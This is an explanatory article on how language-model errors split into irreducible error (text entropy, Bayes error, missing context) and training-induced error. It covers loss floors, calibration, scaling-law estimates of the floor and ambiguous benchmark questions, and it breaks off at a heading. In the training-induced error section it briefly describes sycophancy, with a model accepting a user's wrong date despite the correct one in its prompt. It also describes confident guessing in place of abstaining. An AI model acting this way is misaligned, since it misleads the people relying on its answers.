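# Irreducible error and training-induced error in language models

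## What makes an error irreducible?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues text in the style of its training text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then uses demonstrations, human preferences between answers, and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

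The finished models still make mistakes, and the mistakes have different origins. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call confident, plausible but false statements like these hallucinations.

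When a language model gives a wrong date, two different things may have gone wrong. If the correct date appeared nowhere in the training text, no model trained on that text could have supplied it. But the model could have replied "I don't know", and its training made it likely to give a date anyway. The first failure calls for more data or a search tool, and the second for a different training objective or way of grading answers. Separating them requires a few definitions, most of which are older than language models.

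### The loss and its floor

Pretraining minimises the next-token loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

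A language model cannot reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding words only partly determine what comes next. Suppose that after the words "For breakfast she had", writers continue with "toast" 70% of the time, "eggs" 20% and "porridge" 10%, while a model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Next token | True probability p | Model's probability q | Cost if the model used p (−ln p) | Actual cost (−ln q) |
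|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.693 |
| eggs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.609 | 1.204 |
| porridge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.303 | 1.609 |
| Average, weighted by p | | | 0.802 | 0.887 |

The model's loss is 0.887 nats. A perfect predictor, one whose probabilities equal the true ones, would still pay 0.802. Adding and subtracting ln p(y) inside the average gives the general rule:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,[-\ln q(y)] \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\,[-\ln p(y)]}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

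The entropy depends only on the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p, and here it is 0.085 nats. It is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, so the negative of the divergence is at most Σq − Σp = 0. The divergence is zero only when q equals p everywhere.

Averaging both terms over all contexts splits any model's loss into an entropy floor, written E, and the excess above it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) named these parts "irreducible loss" and "reducible loss". *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even a predictor that knows p exactly cannot get its average loss below E. Similarly, knowing the exact odds of a lottery does not reveal the winning ticket. In practice nobody can look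 up p, because almost every long passage occurs only once. Researchers have to estimate E by fitting a curve to the losses of real models and extrapolating, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the curve.

### Bayes error

Loss measures the quality of a model's predicted probabilities, but users mostly care whether the answer was right. By that measure, the irreducible error is the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible predictor that sees only the given input.

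In the breakfast example, the best single guess is "toast", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is therefore 0.3, and knowing p exactly does not lower it. A model can have reducible loss without having reducible error. The imperfect model's loss is 0.085 nats above the floor, but it also ranks "toast" first, so its error rate is still 0.3.

The error rate also depends on how a program chooses words from its probabilities. If it samples from them instead of always taking the most likely token, even the perfect predictor fails to match the writer's word 46% of the time (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities), and the imperfect model fails 57% of the time. Sampling alone adds 16 points to the perfect predictor's error rate.

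### Entropy is not falsehood

If a model writes "eggs" where the original author wrote "toast" in a sentence about breakfast, it would be odd to call that a mistake. "Toast", "eggs" and "porridge" are all sensible continuations, and the model has said nothing false. Computer code is a clearer example. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, notes that many token sequences, differing in variable names or layout, satisfy the same specification. The entropy over tokens is well above zero even though every one of those programs passes the tests.

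If a corpus always states a popular misconception in the same words, the entropy at that point is close to zero, and a perfect predictor of the corpus will reproduce the misconception.

A model can also avoid errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that never state a falsehood. One perfectly predicts an infinite, error-free corpus and has the lowest loss any model can have. The other replies "I don't know" to everything and has a very high loss. In an earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful version of the second model, which combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

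So a minimum achievable loss does not imply a minimum rate of false statements, and a model whose loss is close to that minimum can still make false statements often. Suppose a model perfectly predicts a 1,000-token biography except for the one birthday in it, for which it spreads its probability evenly across 365 days. The birthday adds ln 365, or 5.9 nats, to the total loss, which is only 0.006 nats per token when averaged over the whole text. That gap would be easy to miss on a loss curve, yet a birthday sampled from the model would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

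### Three ways to miss the best predictor

Statistical learning theory divides the gap in error between a trained model and the best possible predictor into three parts. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* sets out all three by comparing four predictors: the best one of any kind, the best one in the family the designer has chosen, the one in that family that fits the training examples best, and the one the optimisation algorithm actually returns. Each part is the error added between one predictor and the next.

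*Approximation error* is the error that comes from the choice of model family. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues test this family on two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...", which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it errs at least half the time, however much text it has trained on.

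*Estimation error* comes from having a finite sample. Suppose the training text contains the breakfast sentence only ten times, with "toast" in five of them, "eggs" in three and "porridge" in two. The probabilities that fit this sample best are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as those of the model in the table. The model family could have represented the true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so all 0.085 nats of reducible loss are estimation error.

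*Optimisation error* arises when training stops before the model reaches the best fit. A network usually starts with nearly even probabilities. If its developers run out of computing time while it still gives "toast" 40%, its shortfall from the best fit to those ten sentences is optimisation error.

Reducing one of the three parts can increase another. A larger family lowers approximation error but raises estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower estimation error. Language-model researchers usually merge two of the parts. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, splits the loss into the entropy of text, a term for model size, and a single term for both limited data and the fact that training typically passes over the data only once.

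The classical split has no term for a badly chosen objective, because all three parts measure distance from the minimum of one chosen loss. If that loss rewards the wrong behaviour, all three can be zero while the model still does something its users would call an error.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies this to tokens. If a calibrated model's prediction gives some token a 70% probability, that token comes next in 70% of all the contexts where the model makes that same prediction.

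Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to an event in a set of cases where it happens 60% of the time. Its average loss on those cases is 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so training favours that adjustment if the optimiser can make it. Measurements of base models support this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues corrected the probabilities of 45 checkpoints (saved copies) of openly available models after training, and the loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%, which means there was very little miscalibration left to remove. Post-training can undo some of this calibration because it optimises a different objective.

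Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Imagine a town where it rains on 30% of days, and where a barometer reading settles in advance whether it will rain. A forecaster who never looks at the barometer and announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster's loss is 0.611 nats, the floor is zero, and so the whole loss is ignorance. The equivalent among language models is a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use it to show what calibration leaves out. For a calibrated model,

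$$\text{average entropy of the predictions} = \text{entropy floor} + \text{information in the context that the model fails to use}$$

and the left-hand side alone does not reveal how much belongs to each term on the right. A calibrated model that gives "toast" 50% may be facing an open question, or it may be missing a clue three pages back.

Calibration does not prevent false statements. A calibrated base model that cannot tell which of 365 dates is correct will spread its probability over them, and sampling will then produce one. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that such models must invent some arbitrary facts, even when their training text contains no errors. This kind of calibration concerns probabilities over text, which are separate from a model's confidence in its own answers. That confidence can be well calibrated even in a model that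 knows very little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has the harder task of judging how far to trust its answer.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have long described much of this with two terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Textbooks usually call the first irreducible and the second reducible. For a calibrated language model, the entropy floor corresponds exactly to aleatoric uncertainty and the reducible loss to epistemic uncertainty. *DEUP* (2021) makes the same distinction for individual inputs, counting the risk of the best possible predictor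 as aleatoric and any risk above that as epistemic. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), aleatoric uncertainty in language often appears where several responses are equally valid or a phrase is ambiguous.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) depends on the setting, including what the predictor knows. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss with better than even odds. That knowledge would make the uncertainty epistemic without any change in the coin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the field, concludes that neither notion is absolute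 and that a change of setting can turn one into the other.

Specialists disagree even about simple cases. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error remains no matter how much data is added. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a curve would. Both are mathematically correct, but they differ because the first holds the family of models fixed and the second lets it change.

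"Reducible" is also ambiguous. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a richer kind of data would remove. For example, more issues of a newspaper that never prints private birthdays would not reveal one, but a page of a civil register would.

### Irreducible relative to what?

Whether an error is irreducible depends on what is held fixed. For language models, the four things that matter are the input, the training data, the model's size and design, and the objective.

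The entropy floor depends on the input, which is the easiest factor to overlook because the floor looks like a constant of the language. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats the floor as a function of how much preceding text the predictor can see. Conditioning on more text never raises entropy on average, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, though a particular extra sentence can make the next word less certain. The trigram model's failure on "her mind" and "his mind" is approximation error if the input is the whole sentence, because a better design removes it, but Bayes error if the input is only the words "out of", because no design can help.

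Suppose a language model is asked for an obscure person's birthday. The prompt contains only the question, the date appears nowhere in the training text, the model's size is fixed, and its training rewards right answers but gives nothing for "I don't know". Under these four conditions, the model's best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, ignoring leap years and seasonal patterns in births.

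The error can become reducible if the input changes. If someone pastes the person's obituary into the prompt, or the model finds it with a search tool, the model only has to read the answer, which even a small model can usually do with no further training. If the difficulty was that two people share the name, a clarifying question may be enough. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that, in conversation generally, an ambiguity that looks irreducible in a single exchange becomes reducible once the model can ask questions.

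If the prompt again contains only the question, but the obituary is added to the training text, a model trained on that text could learn the answer, though a single mention may not be enough.

Network size matters only if the training text contains the fact. A small network may lack the parameters to store one date among hundreds of millions of other facts, and in that case a larger network would remove the error. If the obituary giving the date is missing from the training text, a network of any size would still be right only once in 365 tries.

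The last variation restores the original setup and changes only the objective. A wrong answer now loses L points, a right one still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. A guess is worth 1/365 − L × 364/365 on average, which is negative when L exceeds 1/364, so almost any penalty makes abstaining better than guessing. A model that learned to abstain would know no more about the person than before, but it would no longer give a false date in 364 of every 365 attempts, or the correct date in the remaining one.

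That last change identifies training-induced error, which a model of the same size, with the same data and input, would avoid under another objective, reward or grading rule. This category includes more than guessing. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes how post-training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Suppose the obituary is in the prompt, but the user insists on the wrong date and the model agrees. The input contained the information the model needed, and a different reward could have prevented the error.

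Whether an error is irreducible also depends on what counts as an error. If "I don't know" counts as one, no training objective could have prevented the model from failing on the unrecorded birthday, so the failure comes from the data. If only false statements count, the same wrong date is training-induced. Sources also differ on whether errors from missing knowledge are irreducible. Kalai and colleagues treat the birthday error as reducible because a perfect predictor of error-free text would get the date right. Majumdar treats world knowledge that the prompt lacks as missing context, so the resulting error is irreducible until someone supplies that knowledge.

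## How close is text prediction to its entropy floor?

A language model's loss is easy to measure, but its entropy floor has to be estimated because nobody knows the true probabilities of text. Researchers have done this since 1951, first with human readers and later by extrapolating the loss curves of trained models.

### Shannon's guessing experiments

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used a person as the predictor. He reduced English to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and asked a reader to guess a hidden passage one symbol at a time. The reader guessed each symbol until correct, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses.

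An identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from these counts alone. The entropy of the counts is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

The same counts also give a lower bound. Suppose the reader needs one guess for 80% of the letters and two guesses for the other 20%. This could mean that every letter was an 80–20 choice, which amounts to 0.72 bits per letter (a bit is 0.69 nats), or that 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses between two candidates, which amounts to only 0.40 bits. We cannot tell from the counts which is right.

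With no preceding text, Shannon's lower and upper bounds on the entropy of English were 3.2 and 4.0 bits per letter. When the reader could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or 0.42 and 0.90 nats. The lower bound assumes that the reader ranks possible letters as well as a perfect predictor would. A reader who ranks them badly needs more guesses, which makes English look less predictable than it is.

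### The Chinchilla law

Scaling laws replaced the human reader with a series of trained models. For the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the size term (with N) and the data term (with D) shrink towards zero, leaving E as the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

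DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.08 nats, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.16 nats. The formula therefore predicts a loss of 1.94 nats, of which 0.25 is reducible.

Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data points from a published figure and found that the original parameters fit the data poorly. Their corrected fit has a higher floor and a data term that shrinks faster.

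| Fit | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The two predictions for Chinchilla's loss differ by only 2%, but the correction cuts the estimated reducible loss by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16 nats. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) also obtained a floor of 1.82 by refitting the reconstructed data.

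### Why a fitted floor is an extrapolation

E is the loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text. Even getting close to that limit is far out of reach. Under the original fit, a model within 0.01 nats of the floor, with half of that shortfall due to size and half to data, would need about 280 trillion parameters and 360 quadrillion training tokens, roughly 4,000 times Chinchilla's parameters and 250,000 times its training text. The value of E therefore depends on the shape of the curve that researchers choose, and several shapes fit the available data well.

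The simplest choice is a pure power law without E, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the true curve has a floor, its slope on those axes is the exponent a multiplied by (L − E)/L, the reducible share of the loss. When half the loss is reducible, a fitted straight line will therefore have about half the true exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found this effect in six models from Pythia, an open family trained on the same 300 billion tokens at every size. Leaving out E nearly halved the fitted exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. Henighan and colleagues also left out E when they reported an exponent of 0.07 for language in 2020, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect that this figure is too low for the same reason.

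Some researchers still use the pure power law. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, fit one to small GPT-style models within a fixed range of computing budgets. This is reasonable for predictions within that range, but the formula implies that the loss approaches zero as computing power grows, so it cannot help locate a floor.

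Including E does not settle the matter either. When Barkeshli and colleagues held back a fifth of the Chinchilla data and predicted it from the rest, a small neural network and a kernel method (a standard way of fitting smooth curves) had roughly half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula. Fitting a separate curve for each model size also worked better, and the exponent for data then varied from about 0.3 to 0.6 between sizes, whereas the Chinchilla formula uses a single value. But the neural network and the kernel method have no term for the floor, and the Chinchilla formula, which has one, describes the data less accurately.

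Artificial data offer a partial check, because their floor can be calculated. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 nodes with about 13 links each. Every neighbouring node is equally likely to come next, so the floor is about 2.6 nats per step. A constant plus a power law fit the losses with 7 to 24 times less squared error than the best exponential curve. This supports using a power law with a floor, even for data that contain no power laws. But the exponents were roughly 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for amount of data, well above the 0.35 and 0.51 they measured for small models of real text, so the result does not show how the curve for language continues.

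The choice of formula changes the estimated floor most in a study of computer code. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. They fitted the losses with the Chinchilla formula and with Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on the model's size. Both formulas fitted the losses to within about 1% on average, but the estimated floor was 0.219 nats per token with the Chinchilla formula and 0.0000008 with Farseer.

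Luo and colleagues then trained three more models, each with more computing power than any of the 117, and got losses between 0.254 and 0.259. If the Chinchilla floor is right, 86% of the lowest loss is irreducible, compared with almost none of it if the Farseer floor is right. Farseer predicted the three losses better, with errors of 0.1% to 1.0%, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for Chinchilla. However, the largest of these models had 6.4 billion parameters, and the formulas disagree seriously only at much larger scales. For a model with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, the fitted Farseer formula gives a loss of about 0.07 and the Chinchilla formula about 0.23, but nobody has tested either prediction.

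Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a floor near zero, but it holds only for the training text. In a finite collection of text, almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it and the empirical entropy of the next token is zero. A large enough model could memorise these continuations. But two programmers who had written the same 4,095 tokens could still choose different names for their next variable, and memorising one programmer's file would not help a model predict the other's choice. Since scaling laws usually describe loss on text the model has not seen, as in this study, the relevant entropy is that of the programmers' choices.

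### The 2026 estimate for web text

The newest estimate comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who in November 2026 measured the loss of 77 public checkpoints on recent web pages from the August 2026 crawl of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The models are less likely to have seen recent pages in training, though these pages can contain older quotations. To compare models with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), the researchers divided the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. In English, a byte is roughly one character.

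Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the floor from a smaller set of models, made up of 28 groups of similar models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters per model. They fitted each group's average loss as a floor plus two power laws, one for the part of the loss that pooling the group's predictions removes and the other for the rest of the loss above the floor. They fitted separate power laws for each family but a single floor for all five. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte.

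To find a plausible range for the floor, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set it to other values, refitted the remaining curves and kept every value that described the data nearly as well. This gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352. Two existing models had achieved losses below 0.352 on the same pages, so the floor could not be that high. The researchers therefore lowered the upper limit to 0.334, the lowest loss they had measured. The range thus includes the possibility that the best model they tested has already reached the floor.

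The table compares five base models on the same 96 passages. Each model had at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the researchers did not score the first 64 tokens because so little text came before them.

| Base model | Loss (nats per byte) | Reducible loss if floor is 0.317 | Reducible loss across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0 to 0.074 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.007 to 0.080 |
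| GLM-4.5 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.019 to 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.032 to 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.061 to 0.135 |

The reducible share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss is 5% with the central estimate of the floor and 22% with the lowest plausible one. The smallest Pythia models, with 14 million parameters, have an average loss of 0.915 nats per byte on these pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has closed about 97% of the distance from that loss to the central floor, or 89% of the distance to the lowest one. Language models have therefore removed most of the loss they can remove on this kind of text, but the uncertainty about how much remains is larger than the central estimate of that amount.

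The uncertainty may be wider, because the range assumes that the chosen formula is correct. The largest models in the Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters, average 0.446 nats per byte, so the curve has to extend far below the losses it was fitted to. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a single power law instead of two. Both versions predicted the losses of model sizes left out of the fit about equally well, with typical errors of 0.003 to 0.009 nats per byte. Those errors are not much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated gap of 0.016.

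Small differences in the assumed floor can also greatly change other predictions. For instance, the researchers estimated how large two Pythia models would have to be before their pooled predictions beat those of a single model twice the size of each. Across the plausible range of floors, the estimate varied from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model.

### Why English has no single floor

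DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss of 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter. This does not contradict his experiment, because his reader saw 100 letters of context, while the model had up to 1,024 tokens, or nearly 5,000 characters. The texts also differed, and his reader was not a perfect predictor. An entropy floor applies only to a particular unit, collection of text and context length.

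A floor in nats per token depends on the tokenizer. On the August 2026 pages, Pythia's tokens average 4.7 bytes and Delphi's average 4.9, so a floor of 0.317 nats per byte is 1.49 nats per token for Pythia and 1.56 for Delphi, although the text is equally predictable in both cases. The Chinchilla estimates of 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token use another tokenizer and a different collection of text, so they are not directly comparable with the lower 2026 figures. Dividing by bytes removes most of the tokenizer's effect, but not all of it, because a limit of 1,024 tokens still covers slightly more text for a model with longer tokens.

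The choice of text can matter more than the choice of model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their estimate on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, and found a floor of 0.385 nats per byte (range 0.320 to 0.417). Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.479 on C4 but only 0.395 on the recent pages. That difference of 0.084 is larger than the model's estimated gap to the floor on the recent pages.

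Another of their estimates used educational web pages and only 512 bytes of context. The working floor there was 0.411 nats per byte, and the best measured model was Kimi-K2 at 0.442, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.473. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was ahead on the recent pages with more context, so which model is closest to the floor can depend on the test.

Let Hₙ be the average entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. Extra context cannot raise this average, so Hₙ falls or stays level as n grows. A model that reads passages of T tokens predicts some tokens from very little context and others from almost the full passage. Its floor is the average of H₁ through H_T, so a longer context lowers the floor.

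*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* examines how quickly Hₙ falls. Counting what follows each passage would not work, because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length. The researchers instead trained models on more and more text and measured the loss separately for each amount of preceding context. Each of these losses is an upper bound on Hₙ. For short contexts, the bounds settled towards the same curve for several kinds of model, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text. It followed a power law:

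$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

H∞ is the entropy that would remain with unlimited context. The exponent γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On WikiText, doubling the context therefore shrinks the difference between Hₙ and H∞ by about 17%, and halving the difference takes about 14 times as much context.

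Longer context also helps to explain why more training data lowers the loss. A model can learn to use a word n tokens back only if its training text shows a connection between tokens that far apart. These connections weaken with distance, in proportion to n^−β, where β was 0.94 for WikiText. Random variation can hide a weak connection, but with P training tokens that variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√P. Setting the strength of the connection equal to the random variation gives the greatest distance at which the model can still detect it:

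$$n^{-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^{*} \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Ten times as much text extends this distance about 3.4 times on WikiText. If the model quickly learns to use everything within reach, its loss will be close to the entropy at distance n*. Substituting n* into the power law for Hₙ gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The predicted exponents, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, agree with the loss curves of models trained on each collection, even though the calculation does not involve fitting those curves. Another explanation of such power laws starts from the many facts that appear only rarely in text.

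The theory gives a rate of decline but no value for the final floor. The experiments covered distances of a few tens of tokens, where the researchers could treat H∞ as negligible. Modern models accept more than 100,000 tokens of context, and nobody has shown that the same power law continues that far. If it does, a floor estimated with 1,024 tokens of context will be too high for a model with an entire book in its context.

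Many scaling studies nevertheless treat E as a property of the data alone. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared models that process images through a separate trained network with models that read image patches directly. They made this assumption when they predicted that the simpler design would catch up at around 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. The assumption is reasonable here because both designs used the same mixture of data and divided images equally finely. It would be less reasonable for two models with different context lengths.

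### What the gap reveals about wrong answers

At the central estimate, 95% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss comes from the different ways writers could have continued their sentences, so it is not evidence of mistakes. If the other 5%, or 0.016 nats per byte, is reducible, it adds up to about 77 nats over a text of 1,000 Pythia-sized tokens. Spread evenly, this means the model gives each correct token about 7% less probability than a perfect predictor would, a difference few readers would notice. But complete ignorance of a birthday adds 5.9 nats of loss, so the same 77 nats could come from 13 birthdays about which the model knows nothing. With the lowest plausible floor, the reducible loss would be enough for 58 such birthdays, and with the highest it would be zero. Because both kinds of error can produce the same average loss, that average cannot show whether the model's remaining errors are slightly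 poor word choices or false facts.

An average over web pages also gives most weight to whatever is common on them. Learning a fact that appears on one page in a million hardly changes the average, but it matters to the person who asks about that fact and needs a right answer. Chen and colleagues found that even a much narrower average, a single loss for all the image material, could hide large differences. On science and mathematics material with images, their simpler design was almost as efficient as the standard one at the largest training budget, but it remained well behind on captions for photographs.

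Finding out how often a model is wrong therefore requires a test with an answer key. Such a test measures errors directly, but its questions can be ambiguous and its key can contain mistakes.

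## How much measured error comes from unclear questions and wrong answer keys?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's measured error is the share of its answers that do not match the key. A mismatch can be the model's mistake, but it can also occur because the question leaves out a detail that settles the answer or because the key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. On eight of the 14 text-only benchmarks, faulty questions and keys caused more than half of the errors that models appeared to make.

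### Questions that do not settle the answer

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, includes one that describes ten stalls of cows and then spreads new cows over "the twenty stalls". MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, includes an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without giving the equation. Anyone who sees only the question has to guess what the writer meant, so questions like these can have a Bayes error above zero. The most helpful reply may be to point out the fault, but a grader that gives no credit for abstention marks that reply wrong.

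Majumdar measures this kind of limit with a quantity called the reliability ceiling. Let X be the prompt and Y the desired answer. H(Y) is the entropy of the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces that entropy. The ceiling is the fraction of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

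Suppose a task has 1,024 equally likely answers, or 10 bits of entropy, and each question narrows them down to two equally likely candidates. One bit remains, so R* is 0.9. A model's output depends only on the prompt and on random numbers unrelated to the answer, so it cannot contain information about the answer, Y, that the prompt lacks. Therefore, no model of any size can remove more than 90% of the uncertainty.

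Majumdar splits the remaining gap into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \frac{\overbrace{I(S;Y\mid X)}^{\text{resolvable}} + \overbrace{I(U;Y\mid X,S)}^{\text{subjective}}}{H(Y)}$$

Here S is missing context that someone could supply, and U is context that has no fixed value. Dividing the first term by H(Y) gives the resolvable gap, and dividing the second by H(Y) gives the subjective gap. MMLU's law questions have a resolvable gap. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) points out that they assume United States law without saying so. If the two remaining candidates in the example were the right answers in two different countries, naming the country would supply the missing bit and raise R* to 1. Majumdar's main example of the subjective gap is creative writing, where the right output depends on the reader and the cultural moment. Extra context can't close this gap, because it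 can raise the ceiling by at most the size of the resolvable gap.

R* is easy to mistake for accuracy. In the example it is 0.9, but even the best possible model is right only half the time, because it has to choose between two equally likely candidates.

The definition also works better for ambiguous questions than for missing knowledge. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of the resolvable gap, but a question about a named person's birthday has only one correct answer, so H(Y|X) is zero and R* is 1, even if no model knows the date. R* falls below 1 only if the probabilities describe what a reader of the question knows.

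Tasks with many acceptable outputs are a harder test of the idea. Suppose a programming task has 1,024 equally likely specifications, and 1,024 different programs satisfy each one. If Y is the exact text of one program, H(Y) is 20 bits, the specification supplies 10 of them, and R* is 0.5. If Y is the program's behaviour, H(Y) is 10 bits, the specification supplies all of them, and R* is 1. Majumdar accepts this for code and applies the ceiling to behaviour.

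The same reasoning weakens the claim about creative writing. If a hundred different poems would please a reader, a model needs to write only one of them, so it can write a good poem without the low entropy it would need to reproduce a particular one. Some error remains when readers want incompatible things, such as when one insists on rhyme and another dislikes it. But telling the model who the reader is would remove much of that error, so the distinction between resolvable and subjective is less sharp than the formula suggests.

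As evidence, Majumdar compared published benchmarks by their best scores and by how close together the top five were. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores were close together and well below the maximum. On mathematics benchmarks where the top scores were similarly close, they were all near 100%. A ceiling on writing tasks would produce this pattern, but the top models might also score alike because their developers use similar methods, or because judges rarely award full marks for writing. Majumdar acknowledges that R* cannot be observed directly.

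### When people disagree

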